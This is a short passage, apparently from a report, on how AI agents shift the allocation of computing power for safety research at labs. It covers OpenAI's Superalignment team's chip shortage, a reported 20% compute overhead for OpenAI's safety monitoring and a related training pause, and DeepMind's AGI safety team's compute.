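Agents also make computing power matter more to how labs divide safety staff, because a small team with plenty of chips can now run far more experiments than a larger team without them. Lack of chips had already held back OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had an ambitious plan but did not get the chips to carry it out.

OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, and it paused some training of its most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. This overhead is separate from the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised in 2023 for aligning superintelligence, which was for research on how to align future models, not for monitoring models as they work.

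DeepMind's AGI safety team said it had enough computing power in early 2025, but that may have changed as agents took on more research. A useful measure of the split would now have to include staff time, agents' work and computing power for each kind of research.
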